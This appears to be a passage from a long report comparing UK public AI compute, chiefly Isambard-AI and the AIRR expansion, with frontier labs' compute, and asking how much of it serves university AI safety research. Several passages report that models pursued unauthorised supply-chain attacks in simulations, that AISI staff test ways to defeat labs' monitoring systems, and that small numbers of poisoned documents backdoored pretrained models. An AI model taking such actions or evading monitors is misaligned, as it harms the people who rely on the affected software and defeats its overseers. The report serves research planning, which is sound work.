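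UKRI's lotteries could provide the comparison, because winners and losers from the same quality tier should be similar on average. An evaluator could follow both groups for two years and compare their papers, released models and later funding. Any large difference would probably be due to the computing time. The evaluator would have to compare first-time applicants only with each other, because Gateway gives them better odds. Some losers would find GPUs elsewhere, so the comparison would understate the value of free computing time to a group with no alternative.

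This would fit the UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions*, which advises evaluators to plan a clear baseline early and to design experiments that can detect differences in effects between groups. Safety researchers could be one of those groups, although the lotteries might include too few of them to give a reliable answer for several years.

A companion report gives a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of the UK's public investment in AI compute. This estimate covers AI compute investment in general and is not a measured return on Isambard-AI. Salmon does not describe the method, but any such figure depends on how much of the benefit the analysts credit to public money and how far into the future they count it. Safety research would be especially hard to include, because no sale is recorded when a free university paper helps a company avoid a dangerous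 mistake.

### Why evaluators found enough capacity and Bristol found too little

London Economics concluded that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet users' demand in the period it studied. The University of Bristol says that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. These statements refer to different dates and probably to different kinds of demand, so they do not necessarily conflict.

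In mid-2026 McIntosh-Smith said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, *Node to Node*, that the machine was "full all the time now". Emma Hindley, the official in charge of the AIRR, added that the government's analysis of the machine's value was a few months old, and that Isambard-AI "wasn't completely full yet" at the time of that analysis. She did not name the analysis, which could be the evaluation, the report on returns or the work behind both, but the timing fits the evaluation's finding.

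Narayan said in a later answer on Parallel Parliament that Isambard-AI and Dawn had the same number of chips in April 2026 as in July 2025. Demand for them had grown, in large part because of start-ups. The Sovereign AI programme received more than 200 applications in its first three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours, or about 335,000 each on average. Granting them all would have taken the whole of Isambard-AI for about 17 months, leaving no time for universities or AISI.

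Sovereign AI did not grant all the requests, even after the government doubled the start-ups' computing time. McIntosh-Smith said in mid-2026 that most of the machine's newest work came from these companies, which were only just beginning to use it heavily. London Economics had already warned in its evaluation that, as programmes such as Sovereign AI allocate more time, "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity."

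The University of Bristol says that every call was oversubscribed, including those from the months when the machine still had spare capacity, so dates can't be the whole explanation. The Innovator call, which closed in January 2026, had a fixed budget equal to about 4% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. If applicants asked for twice that budget, UKRI would have had to refuse half of the requested time even with thousands of GPUs idle. Winners also had six months to use their hours, so GPUs could be idle long after UKRI had allocated the time.

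The evaluators may have meant only demand from existing users. A machine can meet the needs of everyone with an account while UKRI turns other people away. Salmon doesn't explain how London Economics measured demand, so this is only a likely reading.

For a university safety group, the budget of the call matters more than whether the machine is busy. A group that lost in the Innovator lottery did not benefit from any GPUs that were idle that winter. Now that the machine is full, UKRI also can't increase a call's budget without taking time from other users.

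It is also unclear how hard computing time is to win. The University of Bristol doesn't give the number of applications or awards for each call, and there appear to be no public success rates by route. A call is oversubscribed whether applicants ask for 10% more than the budget or ten times the budget, but a good safety proposal would have an excellent chance in the first case and a poor one in the second.

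Even the 67 million hours requested are an imperfect measure of need, because a company has little reason to ask for less free computing time than it might use. Researchers who expect to compete for a fixed budget may ask for more or less than they want. The number of good projects that UKRI turned away would be a better measure.

### How much compute the whole country needs

The consultancy Technopolis, working with London Economics, tried to measure demand beyond the AIRR. According to Salmon, its study estimates that the UK currently needs 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100 hours, and that national programmes meet about 15% of the demand for advanced compute.

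Those two numbers can't both describe the same total. Using 33 billion GPU hours in a year would take almost 3.8 million H100s running nonstop. If each drew as much power as the limit for an Isambard-AI superchip, together they would draw about 2.5 gigawatts, or 500 times the electricity supply at the Bristol site. Fifteen per cent of the total would be at least 5 billion hours, about 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Dawn added only 1,024 chips, and the other public GPU systems were much smaller than Isambard-AI.

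For Isambard-AI and Dawn to meet 15% of demand at full capacity, total demand would have to be around 380 million GPU hours, roughly a hundredth of the reported 33 to 40 billion. This assumes that Dawn's Intel chips count the same as H100s. Confusing millions with billions wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because Isambard-AI alone could supply 33 to 40 million hours.

The two numbers probably differ because they have different bases. Technopolis may have calculated the 15% from what survey respondents said about their own computing, and the billions from a model of the whole economy, including companies that run AI products on commercial clouds. The questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, covered high-performance computing for AI, measured by the GPUs it requires. That definition fits a university's training runs better than it fits all the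 AI that British companies use. Until someone can match both figures to the same definition, neither is a sound basis for estimating how much of the country's need Isambard-AI meets.

The survey's respondents were also self-selected, because techUK's *Call for input* invited anyone who used or expected to use advanced compute for AI to take part. Technopolis acknowledges that current users of national facilities are probably overrepresented because of how it sent out the invitations, which would tend to make the national share look too high. The survey asked for only one reply from each organisation or research group, so a team of four and a company with thousands of staff could each send one form, and the results depend heavily on how Technopolis weighted them.

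Almost half of the users who responded had access to a local or private cluster. Academics did just under a third of their computing on national facilities, while industry relied heavily on commercial clouds. If the survey is biased in the way Technopolis expects, the true academic share is lower, but it is probably still well above industry's. Universities are therefore affected more than companies when the national machines are full.

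Technopolis also expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion GPU hours a year by 2031, around 30 times the current estimate, which means demand would roughly double every year. The UK government forecast in July 2025 that demand for cutting-edge compute would grow only 5.7 times by 2035, or about 19% a year. The two forecasts probably measure different things, because the gap between them is so wide, and neither includes a figure for how much of the growth would come from safety research.

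The study's analysis of academic papers also does not show how much computing AI safety research needs. Technopolis used five years of records from OpenAlex, a public database of research, and found that AI-related work grew fastest in the arts and humanities, where it more than tripled. That growth may have started from a very small base, and a paper that mentions AI may have needed hardly any computing. AI safety research is spread across computer science and several other disciplines, so a breakdown by discipline would not show it separately.

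### What nobody has counted

The University of Bristol lists making AI systems safer and more secure among the achievements of the machine's first year, but doesn't say how many projects worked on this or how many GPU hours they used. Its examples in One year of Isambard-AI are the data poisoning and pretraining studies. In the podcast, McIntosh-Smith named health as the largest area of work on the machine, but he gave no figure either. Hindley said of the calls for researchers, "This is not about advancing specific areas, this is about advancing science."

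The published experiments don't show how much of Isambard-AI's time goes to safety research. The three models that Tice and colleagues pretrained for their main comparison took about 60,000 GPU hours, or 0.1% of the machine's yearly maximum, and some of that may have run outside Bristol. AISI may have used many times as much for unpublished work. Total safety use might be anywhere from a fraction of 1% of the machine's time to a substantial share.

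Without a count of safety work, outsiders can't tell whether its share has shrunk as the start-ups have started using the machine, or whether universities run much of it or AISI and its partners run nearly all of it. They also can't tell why there is a lack of large university-led studies. If safety groups apply and are turned down, UKRI could help by changing the subject areas of its calls or the way it chooses reviewers. If they don't apply, they more likely lack staff, money for salaries or experience with large training runs, and bigger calls would do little for them.

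The information needed to settle this almost certainly exists, but different bodies hold it. BriCS deducts the node hours each job uses from its project's budget, so it must know how much time each project has used. It may not know about failed applications, but UKRI has those, along with the subject, institution and amount of time requested. AISI knows which outside groups have worked under its allocation. Hindley said she closely follows trends in the kinds of work done on these systems because she has to plan the next ones, so the government probably already has at least a rough breakdown.

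A useful release would list, for each route, the number of applications and awards, the GPU hours requested, awarded and used, and the type of organisation in charge, and would mark which projects are safety projects. AISI's yearly total would need to separate hours used by its own staff from hours used by outside groups.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Oldfield and colleagues' work on activation monitors clearly does, but a study of privacy in AI-generated medical images is harder to classify. UKRI could publish a narrow count, limited to subjects such as alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, and a broader one that adds fairness, privacy and resistance to attack.

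## How far public compute reaches compared with a frontier lab

Even if UKRI gave every GPU hour on Isambard-AI to safety research, the whole UK field would probably have less compute than Anthropic alone uses for it. Free GPU hours make up for some of the missing compute, but university researchers also lack access to companies' most capable private models, and few groups can hire engineers as a frontier lab does.

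### Isambard-AI next to the largest clusters

Isambard-AI's site in Bristol has a 5-megawatt electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, an Amazon site for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre by power in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, was second with about 946 megawatts, roughly 190 times the supply at Isambard-AI's site.

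Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, has to estimate these figures, sometimes from the cooling equipment at each site. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if it has overestimated New Carlisle by that much, the site would still have almost 150 times Bristol's power.

The gap in computing power is wider, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 GPUs, which is 275 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

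Frontier labs also spread their work over many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Number of Isambard-AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 320 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 290 |
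| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 220 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 180 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 110 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies. Their advantage over universities is mainly money, since a university could rent the same GPUs if it could afford them.

Isambard-AI is far too small to train a frontier model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the average speed in Tice and colleagues' study, the whole machine would need more than nine years to match that, about twice its planned service life. Newer models have probably used more. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take Isambard-AI about 24 years.

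However, most of a lab's research compute doesn't go into these giant runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of it on the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final training accounted for 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

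Renting as many GPU hours as Isambard-AI can supply in a year would cost about $83 million at $1.75 per hour. OpenAI spent 60 times as much on research compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Isambard-AI's annual capacity is therefore closer in value to the research budget of a small AI company than to that of a frontier lab, and it has to serve every field of science.

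### What a frontier lab spends on safety research

Labs use most of their compute for work unrelated to safety, so comparing Isambard-AI with a lab's total compute exaggerates how far behind university safety researchers are. Comparing it with the compute labs use for safety research would be fairer, but labs publish very little about this.

Anthropic has released one figure. Safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company did not say how many GPUs this was, but other estimates allow a rough calculation:

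1. Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025.
2. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development that year. If Anthropic did the same, it had about 595,000 H100 equivalents for this work.
3. Six per cent of 595,000 is about 36,000.

That is equivalent to between six and seven Isambard-AIs running continuously, or between five and nine across Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's total compute. The split between research and customers is a guess, so the true number could fall outside this range. Anthropic has also obtained more compute since the end of 2025.

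A lab with 36,000 GPUs could use up the roughly 8 million GPU hours in UKRI's AI open access call in just over nine days. Four models like those of Tice and colleagues would take a little over two hours of the lab's safety compute.

The sevenfold gap is much smaller than the 220-fold one, but it compares Anthropic's safety work alone with all of Isambard-AI. If safety research received 5% of Isambard-AI's time (an illustrative share), it would have the equivalent of about 270 GPUs, and Anthropic's safety work would have 130 times as many.

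Anthropic's figure covers only eight days and depends on what the company counts as safety. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety research or as ordinary product development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to track how compute is allocated, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

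There appear to be no comparable figures from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI has said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure covers monitoring models while they work and doesn't show how much compute OpenAI's safety researchers get for experiments.

*How much of AI labs' research is safety*, another forum post, estimates each lab's focus on safety by having a language model sort the titles of its publications. Publication counts are a poor substitute for data on compute, because a title can't show whether a study took ten GPU hours or a million.

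In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log the GPU hours, type of work and user for every job, and publish totals by use. These records are mainly meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they would also show how much compute goes to safety. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Safety research is such a small category that an error of that size could be as large as the safety figure itself.

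### What surveys show about academic compute

Before the full Isambard-AI opened, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only about one in ten could use H100 GPUs.

The group also tested how much pretraining researchers could do with so little hardware. A model with 1 billion parameters originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, but with better settings it could be reproduced on four GPUs in 18 days. That is about 1,700 GPU hours, so a Gateway award would cover at least five such runs. Fifty people are too few to describe universities in general, but the experiment is good evidence that academics can pretrain small models if they can wait longer for the results.

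Besiroglu and colleagues analysed published research in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). They found that academic-only teams had become rarer in the areas that need most compute, especially large general-purpose models, and that academics increasingly worked with pretrained models from industry instead. They worried that fewer independent researchers would be able to scrutinise influential models, and recommended national computing facilities that gave priority to interpretability, safety and security. The UK has since built a national facility, but its published calls for researchers don't give these subjects priority.

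The most recent figure comes from a May 2026 survey of Isambard-AI's users, in which 87% said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. Olson (2026) reports the result in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, but doesn't give the number of respondents. The survey also left out people who never got access. Some users may have meant that they could not have done the work as quickly or on the same scale. Even so, 87% is high enough to suggest that most users had no easy alternative.

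None of these studies reports results for safety researchers separately. Their needs vary so much that an average would not be very informative anyway.

### Which safety questions public compute opens to universities

| Type of research | Typical GPU hours | What public compute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and fine-tuning on open-weight models | From a few to several thousand | Removes the cost, and lets groups use much larger models |
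| Controlled pretraining of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters | About 100 to 20,000 per model | Makes it possible for most groups, but the larger models need a large award |
| Reinforcement learning on large models | Tens of thousands per run, or far more | Makes medium-sized experiments possible |
| Study of unreleased models | Depends on the company | Nothing |

Many interpretability and fine-tuning projects on small models would go ahead without Isambard-AI, because they fit on a few rented GPUs. The machine makes more difference for work on the largest open-weight models, which are the open models most like the frontier labs' private ones. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 24 of Isambard-AI's GPUs, and few university departments have that many connected GPUs to spare.

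The compute needed for a pretraining experiment rises steeply with model size, because larger models also need more text. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter in their poisoning study. At that ratio, and at the same average speed as before, a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 100 GPU hours to train and one with 13 billion about 18,000. A Gateway award would be enough to train nearly 100 of the smaller models, but it would not be enough for one of the larger ones.

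A group could use Gateway to test many versions of the training text on very small models, then apply for a large award to repeat the best comparisons at 7 or 13 billion parameters. Controlled pretraining like this is the clearest example of safety research that Isambard-AI makes possible. It needs more compute than most university groups have but much less than a frontier lab uses, and researchers can do it without a company's permission.

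Reinforcement learning is harder to support with public compute. This stage of training matters for safety because a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a good score. Reinforcement learning uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining because the GPUs spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at each task.

Suppose a group trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 500,000 attempts, each 50,000 tokens long. Generating the attempts and learning from them takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10²² FLOP in total. At 10% of the GPUs' peak speed, the run would take about 39,000 GPU hours. That is about four Gateway awards. The largest open access award would cover about 35 such runs.

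Repeats matter here because O'Brien and colleagues got very different results from the same setup. Five repeats of two versions would take 390,000 GPU hours. Isambard-AI's large calls can support experiments like this, but a frontier lab can run many such experiments at once, with larger models and longer tasks. Labs also have private collections of tasks and scoring programs that a university would have to build for itself.

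### Models that universities can't study

Compute alone doesn't let a group study a model before its release, because the company has to grant access. AISI has this kind of access. It says it tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and in July 2026 it described how its staff try to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier labs use internally.

Some of the most worrying recent findings have come from tests of frontier models. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models did. The following month AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. A 7-billion-parameter model from a university could not have shown this behaviour, because it could not carry out the task.

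Google DeepMind gives invited outside evaluators higher quotas than ordinary customers but still caps how many questions they can send, according to the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). At least one company said that outside safety tests on its latest model finished only after staff across the company were already using the model.

University researchers can lose access to a closed model without warning, even after it goes on sale. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models at the time. The Commerce Department cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Hazell (2026) explains in *UK Sovereign AI* that Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. Olson describes the ban on foreign nationals as brief, but a British group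 in the middle of an experiment with either model would have had to stop or switch to another. The US later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

Hazell, who works at BriCS, calls the episode "the entire case for sovereign AI", but for safety research the argument is only partly right. A group can keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, and it can run a large one on Isambard-AI. But to study how Mythos 5 behaves, the group needs access to that model, which a British supercomputer can't provide.

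Open-weight models reduce this problem more than any model a university could train on Isambard-AI. In tests of hacking ability, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Universities can therefore study the internals of models that, at least at hacking, are not far behind the best ones on sale.

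The delay still matters if a new kind of behaviour appears only in the latest models. AISI compared the open models with closed models that had already been released, so their gap with companies' internal models may be larger. Universities also depend on companies continuing to release open models, which public compute can't guarantee.

British companies might eventually provide safety researchers with another source of models. Cosine is training a coding model on Isambard-AI and plans to offer it to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. In return for free computing time, Sovereign AI could ask start-ups like Cosine to give safety researchers access to their models. This would be a cheap way to get access, though researchers could not use Cosine's model to answer questions about Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

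### Salaries, engineers and AI agents

Whether compute or staff costs more depends on the size of the project. At $1.75 per GPU hour and $1.30 to the pound, a Gateway award is worth about £13,500. The same sum would pay for about ten weeks of a postdoctoral researcher's work, assuming an illustrative cost to the university of £70,000 a year. For a year-long interpretability project with two researchers, free GPUs would save less than a tenth of the total cost.

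The largest open access award, at 1.4 million GPU hours, is worth about £1.9 million, which would pay for 27 years of the same researcher's time. A university could hardly justify renting that much compute for one project, so work on this scale depends on free compute. But the project still needs people who can manage large training runs, and a frontier lab can afford to employ them full-time.

The difference in staff is hard to measure. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Five of the nine companies in its index answered the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number (more than ten). OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic named several teams, but neither said how many people are in them. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, far more than a typical university group.

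AI agents may change the balance, because they can now do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

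AI agents make inference a form of research labour. With enough compute, a group with few staff could run agents to write code, try out training methods and analyse results. Labs already do this on a large scale. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week the company measured, twice the share that went to safety work.

AI agents could help small groups catch up, because the models in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' experiment were small enough for a university to train. But if agents do the work, a group's compute would also limit how much labour it has. A lab with thousands of spare GPUs could test hundreds of ideas while a university group waited for its next award.

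UKRI's awards don't suit work with AI agents especially well. Many of the best agents run on closed models, which researchers pay to use through the companies' own services, and GPU hours on Isambard-AI don't cover those services. A group could run an open-weight model on Isambard-AI instead. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model on 24 GPUs would use up a Gateway award in 17 days, although that copy could serve many agents at once.

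BriCS's planned inference service would be better because groups could share the same running models. According to Hazell, Doubleword already runs models on Isambard-AI for 90% to 95% less than other leading providers. If academic users could get similar savings, an award would support far more agent work.

Tests of agents need more inference too. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute, and that standard compute limits also affect how fast AI seems to be improving. A university group that stops each attempt early to save GPU hours may therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is. AISI has released a free tool that stops a test once the results are precise enough, which should help groups save GPU hours for the tests that need them.

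### Is more compute what university safety research needs?

Supporters of Isambard-AI argue that it has made new kinds of research possible in the UK. The best evidence in safety is the work of Geodesic Research, which no earlier UK public system could easily have supported. Eighty-seven percent of users say they had no alternative, which suggests the same is true in other fields.

They can also point out that a useful experiment doesn't have to involve a frontier model. Nobody outside a frontier lab can control a frontier model's pretraining data, and even a lab would hesitate to devote a full training run to testing the effect of changing it. Small models are the only practical way to repeat the comparison several times. OpenAI used Geodesic's documents in its own experiments, which shows that such work can interest the labs too.

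Sceptics reply that results from small models may not apply to large ones. The largest known training run used more than 20,000 times as much compute as it took to train one of Tice and colleagues' models. Geodesic's own research partly supports this objection. O'Brien and colleagues' method worked best on the middle of their three model sizes, so a group testing only one size could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

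Other findings have held up better. Souly and colleagues found that 250 corrupted documents were enough to compromise models of every size they pretrained. A consistent result over a twentyfold range of sizes is much better evidence about frontier models than a result at one size, though it doesn't prove that the number stays the same in them. Public compute is most useful to safety research when it is used for this kind of comparison. This is an argument for fewer, larger awards, because training a series of models takes several times as much compute as training one.

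The other objection, which is true for many projects, is that universities need model access and salaries more than GPUs. Researchers could not have used Isambard-AI to find out what GPT-6 Astra does in a simulated attack, and a group without a research engineer would struggle to use a million GPU hours well. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that with a machine of Isambard-AI's size "you can still build something that's good enough". This makes sense for a bank that wants a model to summarise its reports, but a safety researcher who needs to know whether the most capable models are dangerous can't study a weaker one instead.

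But the objection is weaker for controlled pretraining, where a group needs neither a company's permission nor its latest model. Lack of compute was a real barrier to this work, and Isambard-AI has lowered it. UK universities have the most to gain from large awards for this work if the awards also fund engineers. If the government wants independent researchers to study the newest models, it will have to negotiate access with the companies, as it already does for AISI.

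## Planned public capacity against the growth of industry's

The UK government plans to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Safety researchers would benefit greatly if they got a reasonable part of the new capacity. But if the world's total AI compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase about a hundredfold over the same five years, so the AIRR's share of the total would shrink.

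### What the government has promised

The target comes from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. He recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and ministers agreed. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published that July, set the baseline at 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 and the target at 420, with a budget of more than £1 billion.

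The baseline is almost exactly Isambard-AI's advertised speed, which is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Ministers didn't specify the type of arithmetic for the 420 exaflops. The newest AI chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic at roughly twice their 8-bit speed, so the government could reach 420 with about half the hardware if it counted new machines at their 4-bit speeds. Measured the same way as Isambard-AI, 420 exaflops is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s.

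The UK government planned to spend about £250 million on the AIRR in the first stage and about £750 million from 2027. It wants both its own supercomputers and rented cloud computing, and hopes private companies will help to build and perhaps run some of the machines.

Zenith, at Cambridge, is the first part of the expansion to open. HTN reports that it replaced Dawn in the spring of 2026 and increased Cambridge's supercomputing power sixfold. If each of Dawn's 1,024 chips counts as one H100, which slightly overstates their power, Zenith is about the size of Isambard-AI, and the AIRR now has up to 1.8 times its 2025 capacity. The University of Cambridge describes Zenith as a platform for both AI and scientific simulation, with health and energy among its main subjects, but doesn't mention AI safety.

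Cambridge is also getting a £45 million machine called Sunrise, but only nuclear fusion researchers will be able to use it, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*.

In June 2026 the government announced a £750 million machine with a mix of chip types, to open in 2030. The price matches the amount in the roadmap for expanding the AIRR from 2027, so this is probably the same money. If so, most of the twentyfold increase depends on this one machine, and the AIRR could stay at about twice its 2025 size for most of the decade. The new machine may also have to replace Isambard-AI, whose grant period ends in December 2029.

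In its 2025 Spending Review, the UK government committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer at Edinburgh, which is separate from the AIRR and does not count towards its twentyfold target. The government expected the machine to start work in early 2027. It will replace ARCHER2, an older national machine, and will mainly run simulations for fields such as climate science, although it will also be able to run AI.

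None of these plans reserves a share for university safety research. The UK government guaranteed AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit "dedicated" access to the AIRR, and left each to decide how to use its capacity. This is a firmer promise than the "priority access" AISI received in 2023, but the government still hasn't published how much capacity it covers. Everyone else has to apply through a general track or calls for scientific missions such as fusion and medical research.

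The government also said it would favour "big bets over small wins" when it allocates computing time. That could help a group that wants to pretrain a series of models, if its subject fits the call, but it would do little for a small interpretability project.

### Why the public share will probably shrink

To grow twentyfold in five years, the AIRR has to grow about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 98.

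Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the AIRR target is for installed chips and Epoch AI's estimate is for new sales. Even if sales stop growing, new chips keep adding to the installed stock, so the sales have to be added up before the two can be compared.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to about mid-2026. If capacity was 100 units in mid-2025, companies added 160 units over that year to reach 260. If annual additions continue to grow 2.5-fold each year, companies will add 400, 1,000, 2,500 and 6,250 units over the next four years. Capacity in mid-2030 will then be about 10,400 units, or 104 times its mid-2025 level.

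The result depends heavily on how fast sales grow from now on:

| Yearly growth in sales after mid-2026 | Growth in world stock, 2025 to 2030 | AIRR's share of world compute in 2030, if it meets its target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times | 2.2 times its 2025 share |
| 1.44 times | 20 times | Unchanged |
| 1.8 times | 37 times | About half |
| 2.5 times | 104 times | About a fifth |

The public share would fall by almost half even if sales grew only as fast as the AIRR, because world capacity had already grown 2.6 times in the first of the five years. The calculation assumes companies keep all their old chips running. Retiring some would slow industry's growth slightly, but the AIRR will have to retire old chips too.

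Growth in sales has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

Money is a more likely limit. Five large American technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that would be more than the cash their businesses bring in, so they are relying increasingly on debt and outside investors and can't keep doubling their spending every year for long.

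If new compute grows 2.5 times a year while this spending doubles, better chips increase the compute bought for the same money by about 25% a year. This figure is rough because the companies also buy land, buildings and ordinary servers. If chips keep improving at that rate, the AIRR's share of world compute will shrink unless growth in industry's spending falls to about 15% a year or less. That would be a sharp drop from doubling, but it could happen if investors lost confidence in AI.

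Frontier labs are growing faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. University researchers could therefore fall further behind these labs even if the AIRR kept its share of world computing capacity.

Measuring only raw computing power also understates how much newer chips help with running AI agents. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that total compute grew 2.6-fold. Isambard-AI still has the chips it opened with, so as labs use agents for more of their research, its users will fall behind faster than a comparison of exaflops suggests.

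### What twenty times more compute would still buy

Some safety research doesn't depend on keeping up with industry. Repeating Tice and colleagues' pretraining study would take about as many GPU hours in 2030 as in 2026, however much computing power Anthropic has by then. If UKRI made its awards twenty times larger, the biggest would rise from 1.4 million to 28 million GPU hours, enough to pretrain 1,400 models of the size in that study.

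A group could also study larger models. Training compute rises with the square of a model's size if the training text grows in proportion, so twenty times the compute allows a model about 4.5 times larger. A group that can now train models with 13 billion parameters could train models with about 58 billion.

The size of the public share matters more when researchers want to know whether their results apply to the newest models. If frontier models grow faster than the ones universities can train, researchers will have to extrapolate further from university results. Souly and colleagues' result held over a twentyfold range of model sizes, but even that would be weaker evidence about the frontier models of 2030 if they were much further beyond the tested range than today's are.

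The target also looks modest next to what companies have already built. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, then the world's largest AI data centre, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. If the government meets its target, the AIRR will have about as much computing power in 2030 as Colossus 1 had in 2024.

Since August 2024, the record capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months. At that pace it grows twentyfold in two and a half years, half the time the government has allowed for the same increase in public capacity.

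### What the TOP500 ranking misses

Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place on the TOP500 between November 2025 and November 2026 because other organisations added faster machines. Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th over the same period, Salmon reports.

Isambard-AI has dropped four places in the TOP500 and is still close to the front among supercomputers that run scientific simulations. The ranking is misleading for AI, mainly because owners choose whether to enter and AI companies rarely submit their largest clusters. At the end of 2025, the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates had enough compute for more than 1,100 machines of Isambard-AI's size, over twice the number of places on the list.

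The test's 64-bit arithmetic is also a poor match for AI training. Nvidia has cut the 64-bit speed of some newer AI chips to make room for faster low-precision work. A cluster of these chips could train models much faster than Isambard-AI and still rank below it.

Researchers tracking AI computing need other sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiles public information on more than 500 systems, including company clusters. Estimates based on this information are less exact than measured scores, but they cover the machines that matter for this comparison.

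### Electricity, cheaper chips and changes of government

Twenty times as much compute would need about 100 megawatts if the chips were no more efficient than Isambard-AI's. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the real figure should be lower, perhaps 25 to 50 megawatts if they are two to four times as efficient. The government could spread the computing over several sites and rent some of it from cloud companies.

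Even 50 megawatts can be hard to get in Britain. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) is about a private project by Nscale, a British start-up, not Isambard-AI, as Cawley (2026) confirms in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. Nscale plans a 50-megawatt data centre in Essex and hopes to expand it to 90 megawatts.

The site may not get enough power from the grid until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft has given up its plan to be the main customer, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the AIRR directly, but a large new public machine could face the same delay if the government picks a site without a grid connection.

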